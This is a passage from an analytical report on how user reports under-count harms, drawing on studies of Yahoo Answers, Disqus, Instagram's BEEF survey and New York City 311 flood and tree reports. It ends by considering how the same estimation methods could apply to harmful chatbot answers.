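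The correlations alone don't establish that. If the inspectors had rejected exactly half of each user's flags, the correlation would still have been a perfect 1. The correlations do show that people who filed many flags also tended to file many valid ones, which would be unlikely if a few prolific users had filed most of the bad flags. Because the inspectors were checking flagged posts, this test could reveal mistaken flags but not abuse that everyone had missed.

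Flags were a poor guide to which users Yahoo would suspend. About 32% of users had at least one flag, and Yahoo suspended only 16% of those. Even among the 1% of users with the most flags, it suspended only about half. This is partly because people who post a lot collect more flags. Kayes and colleagues therefore calculated how many valid flags a user with a given number of posts typically has, and subtracted this from the user's actual number. A user with 20 valid flags, where 5 is typical, gets a "deviance score" of 15. Among the 1% of users with the highest scores, Yahoo suspended about 64%.

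No score based on flags could find the roughly 40% of suspended users who had never received one. These users posted less than others and had fewer followers, so fewer people saw what they wrote. About 75% of flags came from people within five steps of the flagged user in the network of followers, compared with 9% when the researchers assigned the flags at random. People can flag only what they see, so an abusive user with a small audience may never be flagged. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer in a private conversation, so no one else can report it.

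Kayes and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise suspended users from 29 features, including their flags, their activity and the deviance scores of the people around them. It caught 73% of the suspended users. Only about 60% of suspended users had any flags, so it must have caught some who had none.

About 9,000 of the 100,000 users in the test had been suspended, so a rule that cleared everyone would have been right 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the classifier. At the reported error rates, the classifier would pick out 6,600 of the suspended users and 15,000 others. People would still have to review its list, because Yahoo had suspended fewer than a third of the accounts on it.

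### Testing a scorer against more reports

Kayes and colleagues could test against Yahoo's suspensions rather than flags, but *TrollSpot* (Li, Gharibshah and colleagues, 2018) relied mainly on user reports. It studied 7 million comments by about 200,000 users of Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites.

The researchers required several reports before they treated a comment as bad, because people sometimes report by accident. They classed users with at least 32 bad comments as misbehaving and users with none as benign. They took 200 users from each group, matched by how much they commented, and trained a classifier on 73 features of their behaviour and language, such as the hours at which they posted and how often they used capital letters. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.904.

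Human evaluators checked 40 of the most-reported users and judged every one to be misbehaving. A large number of reports was therefore good evidence of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues noticed that users often tolerated spam if it contained no insults or provocation, so the absence of reports was weaker evidence of good behaviour. When they trained the classifier to tell spammers from trolls and political or religious fanatics, 12 of the users it labelled as spammers did not have that label in the data. At least one of the 12 had posted the same comment three times under one article and five times under another, but labelling that user a spammer still counted as an error in the test.

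Testing a scorer against more reports is therefore circular. The training and test data have the same gaps, so a scorer that misses repetitive spam can score higher than one that recognises it, just as the model that missed the dangerous medical advice scored higher in the example of 100,000 answers. The AUC of 0.904 measures how well the classifier separates heavily reported users from unreported ones. The test left out everyone in between, who would have been harder to classify.

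Cormack and Kołcz calculated how much errors in test labels can distort a spam filter's measured error rate. Suppose that 6% of the labels are wrong and that a filter makes mistakes on 0.5% of messages. If all its mistakes are on mislabeled messages, they will match the labels, and its error rate will appear to be 5.5%. If none are, the rate will appear to be 6.5%. A filter that makes mistakes on 1% of messages could appear to have any error rate from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can appear better if enough of its mistakes match the wrong labels.

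They suggest collecting independent judgements only on the messages where two filters disagree. The judges need only be better than chance, not more accurate than the original labels, as long as their errors are unrelated to the filters' errors. A company could compare two harm scorers this way at a small fraction of the cost of labelling every output. But if both scorers learned from the same reports, they will probably miss the same unreported harms, and the judges never see outputs on which the scorers agree.

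*A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale* (Coppola, 2020) instead proposes that the platform's editors supply the labels and that a model learn to predict their decisions from a post's content and from which users flagged it. The test is no longer circular, because the model has to match the editors' decisions, not the users' flags. The system still needs at least one reliable user to flag each unacceptable post. Coppola believes most platforms have had too many flags rather than too few, but the suspended Yahoo Answers users who had no flags suggest that a platform can have both problems.

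### Learning which reporters to trust

Coppola's model can give some users' flags more weight than others'. Email researchers had already tried this. In *Trusting Spam Reporters*, Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) group near-identical messages into a campaign and add up the trust scores of the people who have reported it. Once the total passes a threshold, the system treats the whole campaign as spam. A few trusted reporters can therefore stop a campaign early, so it reaches far fewer inboxes than it would if the system waited for a large number of complaints.

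Users gain trust by agreeing with reporters who already have it. Spammers could therefore report honestly for a while and then use the trust they have earned to mislead the filter. Zheleva and colleagues slow such attackers by raising a user's trust at most once in each period. In their simulations, the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the accounts.

Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018) base trust on experts' decisions instead. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* was a response to a tool that Facebook had introduced in Germany for flagging false news. Each day, their algorithm, Detective, chooses a few items for professional fact-checkers to review, and the platform blocks those that the fact-checkers find false.

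The model describes each user by three probabilities: of ignoring an item altogether, of flagging a false item after reading it, and of flagging a true item after reading it. Together they determine how often the user flags the items that appear in their feed:

P(flag | false item) = (1 − P(ignore)) × P(flag | read, false)

P(flag | true item) = (1 − P(ignore)) × P(flag | read, true)

The algorithm estimates the two probabilities on the left from the items that fact-checkers have judged. In an invented example, 20% of all items are false. Dana has seen 8 items judged false and flagged 5 of them, and has seen 18 judged true and flagged 1. If the algorithm starts with no information about Dana, it estimates the probability of a flag as (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 60% for false items and (1 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 10% for true ones. The added numbers represent the initial uncertainty and keep a short record from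 producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

So Dana is six times as likely to flag a false item as a true one. When Dana flags a new item, the odds that it is false rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or from a probability of 20% to 60%. Before any fact-checks, both estimates would have been 50%, so Dana's flag would have made no difference.

Eric wants to spread false stories and discredit true ones. He saw the same items and flagged none of the 8 false ones and 11 of the 18 true ones. His estimated flagging rates are 10% for false items and 60% for true ones.

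| What happens to a new item | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody has seen it yet | 20% |
| Dana flags it | 60% |
| Dana sees it and does not flag it | 10% |
| Eric flags it | 4% |
| Dana flags it and Eric sees it but does not | 77% |

Because of Eric's record, the algorithm treats his flags as evidence that an item is true, and his failure to flag an item as evidence that it is false. He would do more damage by flagging at random, since the algorithm could then learn nothing from him. Detective multiplies each item's probability of being false by the number of people who would still see it if nobody blocked it. It sends the items with the highest results to the fact-checkers, and no flag removes an item on its own.

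This method could get stuck if it always used its best estimates. It would keep sending the fact-checkers items flagged by users it already rated as reliable, and might never collect the evidence that another user was more reliable. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the total shortfall of such an algorithm, compared with one given every user's true reliability, can keep growing at a constant rate forever. Detective instead draws a random reliability value for each user from the range that their record makes plausible. It sometimes draws a high value for a user with a short record, and then sends the fact-checkers items that this user has flagged. In a simplified version of the problem, its average shortfall shrinks towards zero, though possibly very slowly.

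Detective was tested on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but with simulated news and flags. Each round had 25 new items, of which fact-checkers could review 5. Detective performed almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm given the correct label for every item, and it remained effective when most users were malicious. An algorithm that gave every user's flags equal weight performed worse as the proportion of malicious users grew.

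Real attackers would be harder to handle than the simulated ones, who gave the wrong answer 90% of the time throughout. An attacker who first earned trust, as Zheleva and colleagues feared, would mislead Detective until fact-checkers caught enough bad flags to change the estimates. The method also assumes that users decide independently. If Dana controlled two accounts with the same record and flagged an item from both, the odds would rise by a factor of 36, and the probability would reach 90% on one person's opinion. A coordinated group could use up the fact-checkers' time this way, although it couldn't get a true story blocked.

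Most users may also file too few reports for anyone to learn how reliable they are. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a 2017 study of LinkedIn in which David Freeman found that only a few users were consistently good at spotting fake accounts.

Methods that discount unreliable people can also discount those who disagree with the majority. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested ways of removing careless or dishonest annotators from data on subjective questions. The methods often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers, most of whose answers statistically resembled everyone else's. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, and beyond that every method moved the average label further from the true average. Similarly, Detective would give less weight to a user who flags a harm that the fact-checkers don't recognise, although filing reports differs from annotating data.

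A convincing falsehood is a greater problem for Detective than a malicious user, because the algorithm treats the lack of a flag as evidence that a story is true. If ten users as reliable as Dana see a false story and all believe it, the estimated probability that it is false drops from 20% to less than 1 in 10,000. The algorithm applies the constant-reporting assumption to each person, so it treats a user as equally likely to flag any false item, but Dana's good record comes from falsehoods that Dana could recognise. Reports can rank content well when the people who see it notice the harm and dislike it, as with insults and most spam. When readers believe or enjoy what harms them, a scorer that gives more weight to reliable reporters counts their silence as strong evidence that the content is harmless.

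## Instagram's survey of bad experiences: what reports had missed

A company can use a survey to find harms that users don't report. In the summer of 2021, Meta's Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users on 22 kinds of bad experience. Of the respondents aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days, as The Record reported in *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*. Instagram could not easily have learned this from reports. Arturo Bejar, who had run user safety at Facebook until 2015, was a consultant to Instagram at the time of the survey. Two years later, he stated in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

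### Twenty-two questions about the past week

The survey was called BEEF, after the "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework", a list of problems that Instagram's researchers had compiled from all the channels through which users complained. Meta (2024) explains the design in a slide deck that became a court exhibit. An existing company survey focused on experiences that broke Instagram's rules. The researchers wanted to include other bad experiences too, so they asked about crashes, lost passwords, too many advertisements and posts that too few people saw, as well as bullying, self-harm and sexual advances.

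Each person got five questions drawn at random from the 22. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" The possible answers were yes, in the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; and no. People who had at least one of the experiences then answered further questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened, how often, who was responsible and what they did about it. With 238,000 people answering five questions each, every question would have had about 54,000 answers on average, so chance variation in the results for all users was small.

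Each respondent was asked about five of the 22 experiences, and 51.6% had had at least one of their five in the past week. The share who had had any of the 22 must therefore be higher. But the 51.6% is not a rate of harm, because someone annoyed by advertisements counts as much as someone who was threatened.

The results for individual questions are more informative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the survey and published some of these results. Its *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports that 30.3% of users had seen misinformation in the past week, 25.3% had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm. Users who had encountered hate, self-harm or sexual advances recalled three or four occasions on average. The researchers counted "10 or more" as 10, so the true averages would be higher if anyone recalled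 more than 10 occasions.

Teenagers were more likely than older users to have had at least one bad experience. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15 and 57.3% at 16 and 17, compared with 31.2% at 45 and older. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, girls were more likely to have felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts (27.4%, compared with 14.6% of boys), while boys were more likely to have been bullied (14.4%, compared with 8.6% of girls).

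### How few people reported anything

In October 2021, Bejar sent the survey's findings to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior managers. Bejar told the Senate that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, that 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 100,000 users, 51,000 would have a bad experience, 510 would report it and about 10 would get the content removed.

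The 1% probably understates how often people report harm. The 51% matches the survey's overall figure, which includes advertisements and app crashes, and users can't report a post for a crash. But even if only a quarter of the 51% had experienced something they could report, and all the reports came from them, the rate would still be only 4%.

Other considerations suggest a lower rate. Someone who receives four unwanted messages in a week and reports one counts as a person who reported, although the other three went unreported. The survey also includes only people who noticed something and minded it, so the 1% covers only the last two steps from harm to report, finding a channel and thinking it worth the effort. If users fail to notice half of all harmful posts, the true reporting rate is half the rate among people who noticed, and this kind of survey would not show the difference.

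### Why Meta's prevalence figures are lower

Meta publishes a different measure, called prevalence. According to CCDH, this is the estimated share of all views on the platform that went to content that broke Meta's rules. In 2021 a Meta executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%, or 5 views in 10,000. In that year's Instagram survey, 25.3% of users said they had witnessed hate within a week.

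The two figures are for different services, but both could be right even for the same one. Suppose someone views 700 posts a week and 0.05% of views, spread evenly, are of hate speech. The chance of seeing at least one such post that week is 1 − 0.9995^700, or about 30%. Hate speech can therefore make up a tiny share of views and still reach a large share of people. If it is concentrated in a few users' feeds, it reaches fewer people, and each of them sees more of it.

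The other difference is that prevalence includes only content that breaks Meta's rules, while the survey let users decide what was hateful, misleading or unwanted. Bejar recalls that during his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically violate policy. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outsiders. A photograph of a party can hurt a classmate who was not invited, and the survey's questions on bullying covered being left out. Perhaps such a photograph should not be removed, and better enforcement of the rules would not remove it.

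| Measure | What it counts | Who decides what is bad | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | People with an experience in the past week | The user | 11.9% of Instagram users received unwanted sexual advances |
| Reports | People who reported a bad experience | The user, within the categories offered | 1% of those with a bad experience |
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking content | The company | 0.05% of Facebook views were of hate speech |

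Prevalence can also capture harms that the survey misses. If readers believe a post promoting a fake cure, they will not tell a researcher that they saw anything misleading, but a reviewer may recognise a violation.

In a 2026 decision against Meta, a judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that the company's prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*). An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, had testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, which may differ from how common the problems are. The judge's finding about disclosure does not establish that Meta miscalculated the prevalence of what its rules prohibit.

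### Meta's reply and the survey's weaknesses

Meta told The Record in 2023 that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings before people post a potentially offensive comment. It also said it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more critical in a March 2025 deposition, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" (Rozen, 2026, for Reuters). Lawyers had asked him about a 2021 survey in which nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. A Meta spokesman pointed out that the figure came from users' own accounts, not from a review of posts.

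That distinction matters more for some survey questions than for others. A reviewer can check whether an image contains nudity, but only the recipient knows whether a sexual advance was unwanted, so reviewing messages could not replace asking the recipient.

Self-reports have weaknesses. People may report an older event as having happened in the past week, or interpret a vague question differently than the researchers intended. Some teenagers may answer yes as a joke. If 5% of all respondents aged 13 to 15 did so, the true figure for sexual advances would be about 8% rather than 13%, which is still many children.

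Missing answers are harder to allow for, and a large sample does not correct the errors they may cause. The survey asked for people's age at the end, and only 67.5% got that far. Respondents who reported a bad experience had to answer a series of extra questions first, so they may have been more likely to give up, which would make the figures for each age group too low. But the most upset respondents may have been the most willing to finish, which would have the opposite effect.

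The age options also started at 13, so younger children, who use Instagram although they are not supposed to, could not give their real age. Bejar told a jury in August 2026 that Instagram's approach to them was "Don't ask, don't tell", according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). Meta rejected the states' claims in that case.

The largest known error was in the analysis. Bejar first emailed Meta's managers a figure of 24.4% for sexual advances at ages 13 to 15, which the research team later revised to 13%. He also wrote in that email that 21.8% of this age group had been bullied and 39.4% had felt worse about themselves. The figures in Meta's deck are far lower for both boys and girls. Unless users whose gender Instagram did not know answered very differently, all three of the original figures were roughly double what they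 should have been. The revised 13% is the figure to use, but a correction this large is a reason to want a second survey.

### Blocking, leaving and keeping quiet

People who had a bad experience usually did something other than report it. The most common response in the survey was blocking or muting the account, followed by closing Instagram. Blocking works immediately and doesn't require a moderator to agree.

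There are more blocks than reports to learn from, but Bejar points out that the company cannot know the reason for a block without asking. Someone may block an annoying friend for a day, or block a predator. Bejar proposes a short optional question after each block. A scorer trained on unexplained blocks would confuse annoyance with harm, just as a spam filter trained on users' clicks confuses unwanted newsletters with spam.

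How much action people took also depended on the problem, with impersonation leading to the most and bullying the next most. Unwanted sexual advances were among the experiences least likely to discourage people from posting, so a company that looked for falling activity would get little warning of them either. The recipient is often the only witness, since 68.6% of those who had received advances said it had happened in direct messages. Of the same group, 93.8% did not know the sender.

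Some people have good reason to doubt that a report will help. By Bejar's figure, one in 50 reported posts is taken down. He has said that when his own daughter reported unsolicited sexual pictures from strangers, Meta either did not respond or replied that its policy had not been violated. Several people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had also been discouraged by being ignored. Everyone in that study had flagged something, so the interviews cannot show how many other people never tried.

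Effort also deters people from reporting, especially when they doubt it will help. Cheryl Coyle, a former primary school principal, testified in New Mexico that she had spent school time "fighting with Instagram" to get help for her students. But a longer process doesn't always put people off. When Bejar's team at Facebook first gave 13- and 14-year-olds a set of questions for dealing with bullying, 11% completed it. A later version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem, and 82% completed it. The team had asked teenagers how they would describe what was happening, and offered help that fitted the answer. These percentages exclude teenagers who never opened the tool.

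Badly chosen categories can also make the reports that do arrive inaccurate. Bejar says platforms often force users to misdescribe their experience to fit a category in the rules. If a girl reports a man's persistent messages as spam because that is the nearest option, a scorer will learn to group the messages with advertising. When his team let teenagers say that someone was just being annoying, fewer reports needed review, and reviewers had more time for the serious ones.

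Fear and shame probably keep many children from telling anyone. In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, often to get money. An investigator told the First Judicial District Court that it causes victims fear, anxiety and shame, and a school official described a sexually exploited student who hid in the bathroom instead of going to class. A child facing sextortion may expect a report to lead to the exposure the offender has threatened. Across the survey as a whole, talking to a parent or close friend was the second least common response.

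Bejar believes that a platform's failure to respond makes such behaviour seem normal. If he is right, some teenagers will stop thinking of sexual messages from strangers as bad experiences, and surveys will begin to miss the harm, as reports already do.

### Using a survey to check a harm scorer

A survey can show that a scorer's training data underrepresent a kind of harm, and by roughly how much. Suppose a company estimates from a survey that its users receive 100,000 unwanted advances and 100,000 insults a week, and users report 200 of the advances and 4,000 of the insults. The reporting rates are 0.2% and 4%. The company could give each report of an advance 20 times the weight of a report of an insult, so that both harms count equally in training.

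Giving the 200 reported advances extra weight works only if they resemble the unreported ones. If users mostly report explicit messages, while most unreported advances start with friendly questions from an adult, the extra weight will help the scorer find explicit messages but not the friendly questions. If the service has no category for sexual advances, there may be no identifiable reports to weight.

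The survey can't fill this gap because it doesn't identify the messages respondents had in mind. Two scorers could flag entirely different sets of 100,000 messages and both match the survey's total. The follow-up questions narrow the search to direct messages from strangers, but many of those are harmless.

Other evidence can identify particular outputs. In June 2019, Meta examined which accounts Instagram was recommending to people the company had identified as groomers, and found that 26% belonged to teenagers, according to an internal document cited by the First Judicial District Court. Because the researchers started with the identified groomers, they could see the individual recommendations without waiting for a child to complain. A company could also ask a random sample of users about one message each had just received. Their answers would apply to identifiable messages, including ones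 nobody had reported, but collecting them would raise privacy problems that anonymous survey totals do not.

The BEEF survey was also designed to test whether safety changes worked. Instagram had withheld one team's changes from a group of users during the first half of 2021. The researchers surveyed both this group and ordinary users, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users, who had received the changes, were less likely to have seen violent images that bothered them, but more likely to be concerned about how Instagram used their data.

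A company could test a harm scorer in the same way, by using it to filter messages for one group but not another. If fewer people in the filtered group then said in a survey that they had received unwanted advances, the filter would have reduced a harm that users rarely report, and nobody would have needed to label messages. The comparison would show whether the scorer helped, but not which of its decisions were right.

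Outsiders can rarely make such checks. Mosseri said in his deposition that Meta does not generally share survey results. Bejar wants regulators to require regular surveys of teenagers, along with quarterly figures on how many people start a report, how many give up at each step and how many reports lead to a removal. Those figures would help distinguish people who never look for the report button from people who find it and give up.

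In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to give an independent auditor access to its raw data. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the audit reports to remain confidential. The auditor is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement, which is a narrower task than finding out what users don't report.

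## Flood reports in New York City: estimating what nobody reported

New Yorkers can report fallen trees, rats and flooded streets through the city's 311 service, which received over 3 million requests in 2021. After a storm, the city uses these reports to decide where to send crews. If a district sends few reports, either few of its streets flooded or few of its residents report floods. Instagram could survey its users to find out what they had not reported, but researchers at Cornell Tech have found two ways to estimate under-reporting from the reports themselves. One uses the fact that floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together, and the other uses cases where several people report the same fallen tree.

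### What neighbouring areas add

Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied the flooding after Hurricane Ida in September 2021, when New York had the heaviest hour of rain in its history. They divided the city into 2,221 census tracts of about 4,000 people each and recorded whether anyone in each tract reported a flooded street.

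Comparing pairs of tracts makes it possible to separate the chance of a flood from the chance of a report, which can't be done by looking only at whether each tract sent a report. Suppose that a city has 1,000 pairs of tracts, and that the two tracts in a pair always flood together. If every pair floods and 10% of flooded tracts send a report, 200 tracts will report. If only 20% of the pairs flood but half of the flooded tracts report, 200 tracts will also report. But both tracts report in about 10 pairs in the first case and about 50 in the second. When one tract reports, its partner must have flooded too, so the proportion of partners that also report equals the reporting rate.

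Real floods are less tidy, so Agostini and colleagues use a statistical model. Each tract has a hidden state, flooded or dry, which depends on the states of its neighbours:

P(flooded | neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (a + b × S)))

S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. The constant a reflects how common floods are, and b reflects how closely neighbouring tracts resemble each other. This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

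A flooded tract then sends a report with probability r, which depends on its population, income, education, median age, share of white residents and share of owner-occupied homes. The model assumes that dry tracts never send reports. If q is the chance of a flood given the neighbours, the chance that a tract without a report has flooded is

P(flooded | no report) = q × (1 − r) / (q × (1 − r) + 1 − q)

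The table shows the result for an invented tract with six neighbours, where a is 0 and b is 0.15.

| Flooded neighbours | Chance of a flood, ignoring reports | No report, reporting rate 30% | No report, reporting rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 86% | 81% | 55% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 0 of 6 | 14% | 10% | 3% |

The lack of a report is weak evidence that the streets stayed dry in a tract where people seldom report, so the model relies mainly on neighbouring tracts there. The evidence is much stronger where people report readily.

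The neighbours' states are hidden too, so the algorithm starts with random guesses. In each of tens of thousands of rounds, it draws a new state for each tract based on the current states of its neighbours, then re-estimates a, b and the reporting rates. A tract's estimated chance of a flood is the share of rounds in which it is drawn as flooded.

If b were zero, neighbouring tracts would provide no information about each other, and the reporting rate would again be impossible to determine. Agostini and colleagues therefore begin by assuming that b is positive and probably near 0.1. The reports after Ida moved the estimate to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.21. But reports may seldom come from two neighbouring tracts together either because floods are only weakly correlated or because few people report them, so the initial assumption about b also affects the estimated reporting rate.

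### Testing the model on later reports

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, when 177 tracts reported a flood. They tested how well it predicted which tracts would report during the rest of the week, when 346 did. One version of the model had a constant reporting rate, and in the other the rate varied with local characteristics. They also tested two simpler methods. One scored each tract by the share of its neighbours that had reported, and the other was a Gaussian process, a standard way of smoothing data across a map.

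Nobody had a full record of the real floods, so the researchers also simulated floods and reports on the map of New York, with reporting rates that varied between tracts. In the simulation, they could test whether each method found the unreported floods.

| Method | AUC for later reports after Ida | AUC for unreported floods in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model with varying reporting rates | 0.680 | 0.642 |
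| Model with a constant reporting rate | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process | 0.629 | 0.501 |

Both versions of the model predicted later reports better than the simpler methods did. Allowing the reporting rate to vary did not improve results on this test, which counts tracts with unreported floods as dry. In the simulation, only the version with varying rates did much better than guessing. Its AUC of 0.642 is modest, given that the simulated floods followed the model's own assumptions.

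*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap between predicting reports and predicting real conditions. The researchers combined 9.6 million 311 reports with about a million city inspections of streets, parks, restaurants and other places, leaving out inspections that a report had prompted. A model trained only on reports made predictions that correlated at 0.54 with the frequency of later reports but only 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings. For a model trained on both reports and inspections, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.53. Choosing between the two models by testing them only on reports would have meant choosing the one that was much worse at finding bad conditions.

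The inspections covered only 5 of the 139 kinds of problem in the data, but reports helped where inspections were scarce. As the researchers withheld more of the rat inspections, the model trained on both reports and inspections kept making useful predictions, while a model trained only on inspections approached random guessing.

### Who reports less

Agostini and colleagues combined their estimates for Ida with those for two other storms. The average reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These figures average the rates of the tracts where each group lives and don't measure individuals' reporting. Tracts with more owner-occupied homes also had higher rates.

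These differences would affect who gets help if the city sent inspectors to the 100 tracts most likely to have flooded without a report. With a constant reporting rate, the model would select tracts with proportionally fewer non-white residents and fewer people without a high school degree than the full set of tracts with no reports. The version with varying rates came closer to the population's make-up. That does not prove it selected the right tracts, since a storm may not affect every group equally. The Gaussian process also came close, but only because its selections were nearly random.

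The model can also treat a difference in flooding as a difference in reporting, because it doesn't account for larger tracts having more streets that could flood. When Agostini and colleagues used population density as the only local characteristic, residents of sparsely populated tracts appeared more likely to report floods. The researchers attribute this to the size of those tracts, and the effect did not appear when they divided the city into rectangles of similar area.

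Photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on residents' reports. *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 926,212 dashcam images from a storm on 29 September 2023. The researchers used an AI model to look for flooded streets, checked 1,000 of its answers by hand, and estimated the flood risk in each tract. About a million people lived in high-risk tracts, and 43% of them lived in tracts with no flood report. Some of those tracts may not have flooded, because a tract could be classed as high-risk without a confirmed flood. At the same estimated risk, tracts with higher incomes or more white or Asian residents were more likely to have a report, and tracts with more Hispanic residents were less likely.

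The dashcam study also shows the value of checking a sample of what a detector does not flag. The AI model flagged 0.2% of the images, and about two thirds of those, roughly 1,200, showed flooding. Franchi and colleagues also checked 500 unflagged images and found flooding in 3. If that proportion held for all the unflagged images, about 5,500 of them would show flooding, more than four times the number correctly flagged. An estimate based on three images is very uncertain, but without the check they would have had no estimate of how many flooded images the model missed.

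### Counting repeated reports

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) counts repeated reports of the same problem to estimate how quickly people report it. The paper studies 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. After an inspection, the city's parks department notes which requests were about the same incident.

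The method assumes that reports of an incident follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently of each other and at a constant average rate. The city doesn't know when a tree fell, but the first report proves that it has fallen. From then until the inspection, the city can count further reports:

reports per day = later reports / days between first report and inspection

Both numbers are totals over many similar incidents. If people send λ reports a day about a fallen tree, the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days, and the chance that nobody reports the tree within T days is exp(−λT). In this invented example, residents clear the tree away themselves if nobody has reported it after ten days.

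| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trees | 10 | 10 |
| Total days between first report and inspection | 100 | 100 |
| Later reports | 20 | 5 |
| Reports per day for each tree (λ) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance that nobody reports a tree within ten days | 14% | 61% |
| Estimated number of fallen trees for every 100 reported | 116 | 254 |

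The two districts report the same number of trees, but District B probably has more than twice as many fallen trees.

The calculation has to leave out first reports, because every tree in the data has one by definition. If the city counted them, the estimates would be 0.3 and 0.15 reports a day, and District A would appear to report twice as fast as District B instead of four times as fast. When the city stops counting also matters. If it always stopped just before the second report, it would always count zero. Liu and colleagues prove that an inspection is a valid end point even if earlier reports prompted it.

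Incidents that nobody reports never enter the data. The estimate of 254 trees assumes that unreported trees differ from reported ones only by chance. If District B also has fallen trees where nobody walks, the reports contain no information about them.

More incidents in New York had only one report than a simple Poisson process would produce. To account for this, Liu and colleagues assume that some incidents, which they estimate at about 66%, can never receive a second report. For example, a resident may have made a personal request for a new tree, or officials may have marked the site as already reported. Since these incidents have no repeated reports, the method cannot estimate how many similar incidents went unreported.

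Among the remaining incidents, for hazards with the same risk score and trees in the same condition, the estimated average wait for a report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For certain problems with roots, sewers and pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Part of the difference between the boroughs may come from the number of people who pass by, since reports came faster in densely populated areas. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to over 900,000 reports in Chicago, where people again reported urgent problems faster and reporting speeds differed between neighbourhoods.

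The researchers checked the estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which brought down many trees at a known time, on 4 August 2020. They sorted the reported incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay. The groups' average estimated delays had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual delays. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing kinds of incident than at predicting when someone will report a particular tree. The check covered only trees that someone reported, and only within ten days of the storm.

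The reporting rates that Agostini and colleagues estimated for floods correlate positively but only loosely with the results for trees, and this correlation is weaker than the one between different storms. Perhaps people who report a fallen tree do not always report a flood, but the two methods also measure different things.

### When the answer depends on prior assumptions

Without neighbouring areas or repeated reports to learn from, researchers need outside information, which can largely determine their estimates. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) studied the reports that 1,973 US colleges published for 2014 to 2019. A low count could mean few assaults or a low reporting rate, and the reports alone cannot distinguish the two, so they took plausible ranges for both the number of assaults and the reporting rate from a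 national crime survey. They estimated that students reported 17.3% of assaults in 2014 and 24.2% in 2018.

Some victims may not tell the survey's interviewers either. When Bradshaw and Blei assumed lower reporting rates from the start, the model estimated lower reporting rates and more assaults. Data from more colleges would not solve this. The upward trend in reporting was more reliable. Even when they assumed that reporting rates were 75% lower, the growth in reports between 2014 and 2018 looked more like an increase in reporting than an increase in assaults.

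### Similar conversations and repeated answers

None of these researchers applied their methods to chatbots, so we can only infer how well the methods would work there. The closest equivalent of a neighbouring tract is probably a similar conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Most of them are patients who believe it, but a few are nurses who recognise the mistake and report it. A model could use the nurses' reports as evidence that the patients received a harmful answer too, just as reports from one tract suggest a flood in the next. It could also estimate a separate reporting rate for each group, if the company knew enough about its users.

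This method works only if similar conversations carry similar risks. Neighbouring streets usually get the same rain, but two answers can differ by a single "not" and give opposite advice, so the company would have to compare what answers recommend as well as how they are worded. People who ask about the same subject also tend to know similar amounts about it. If only patients ask about warfarin, and they don't know enough to notice a bad answer, none of the neighbouring conversations will contain a report and the model will rate the whole group as safe.

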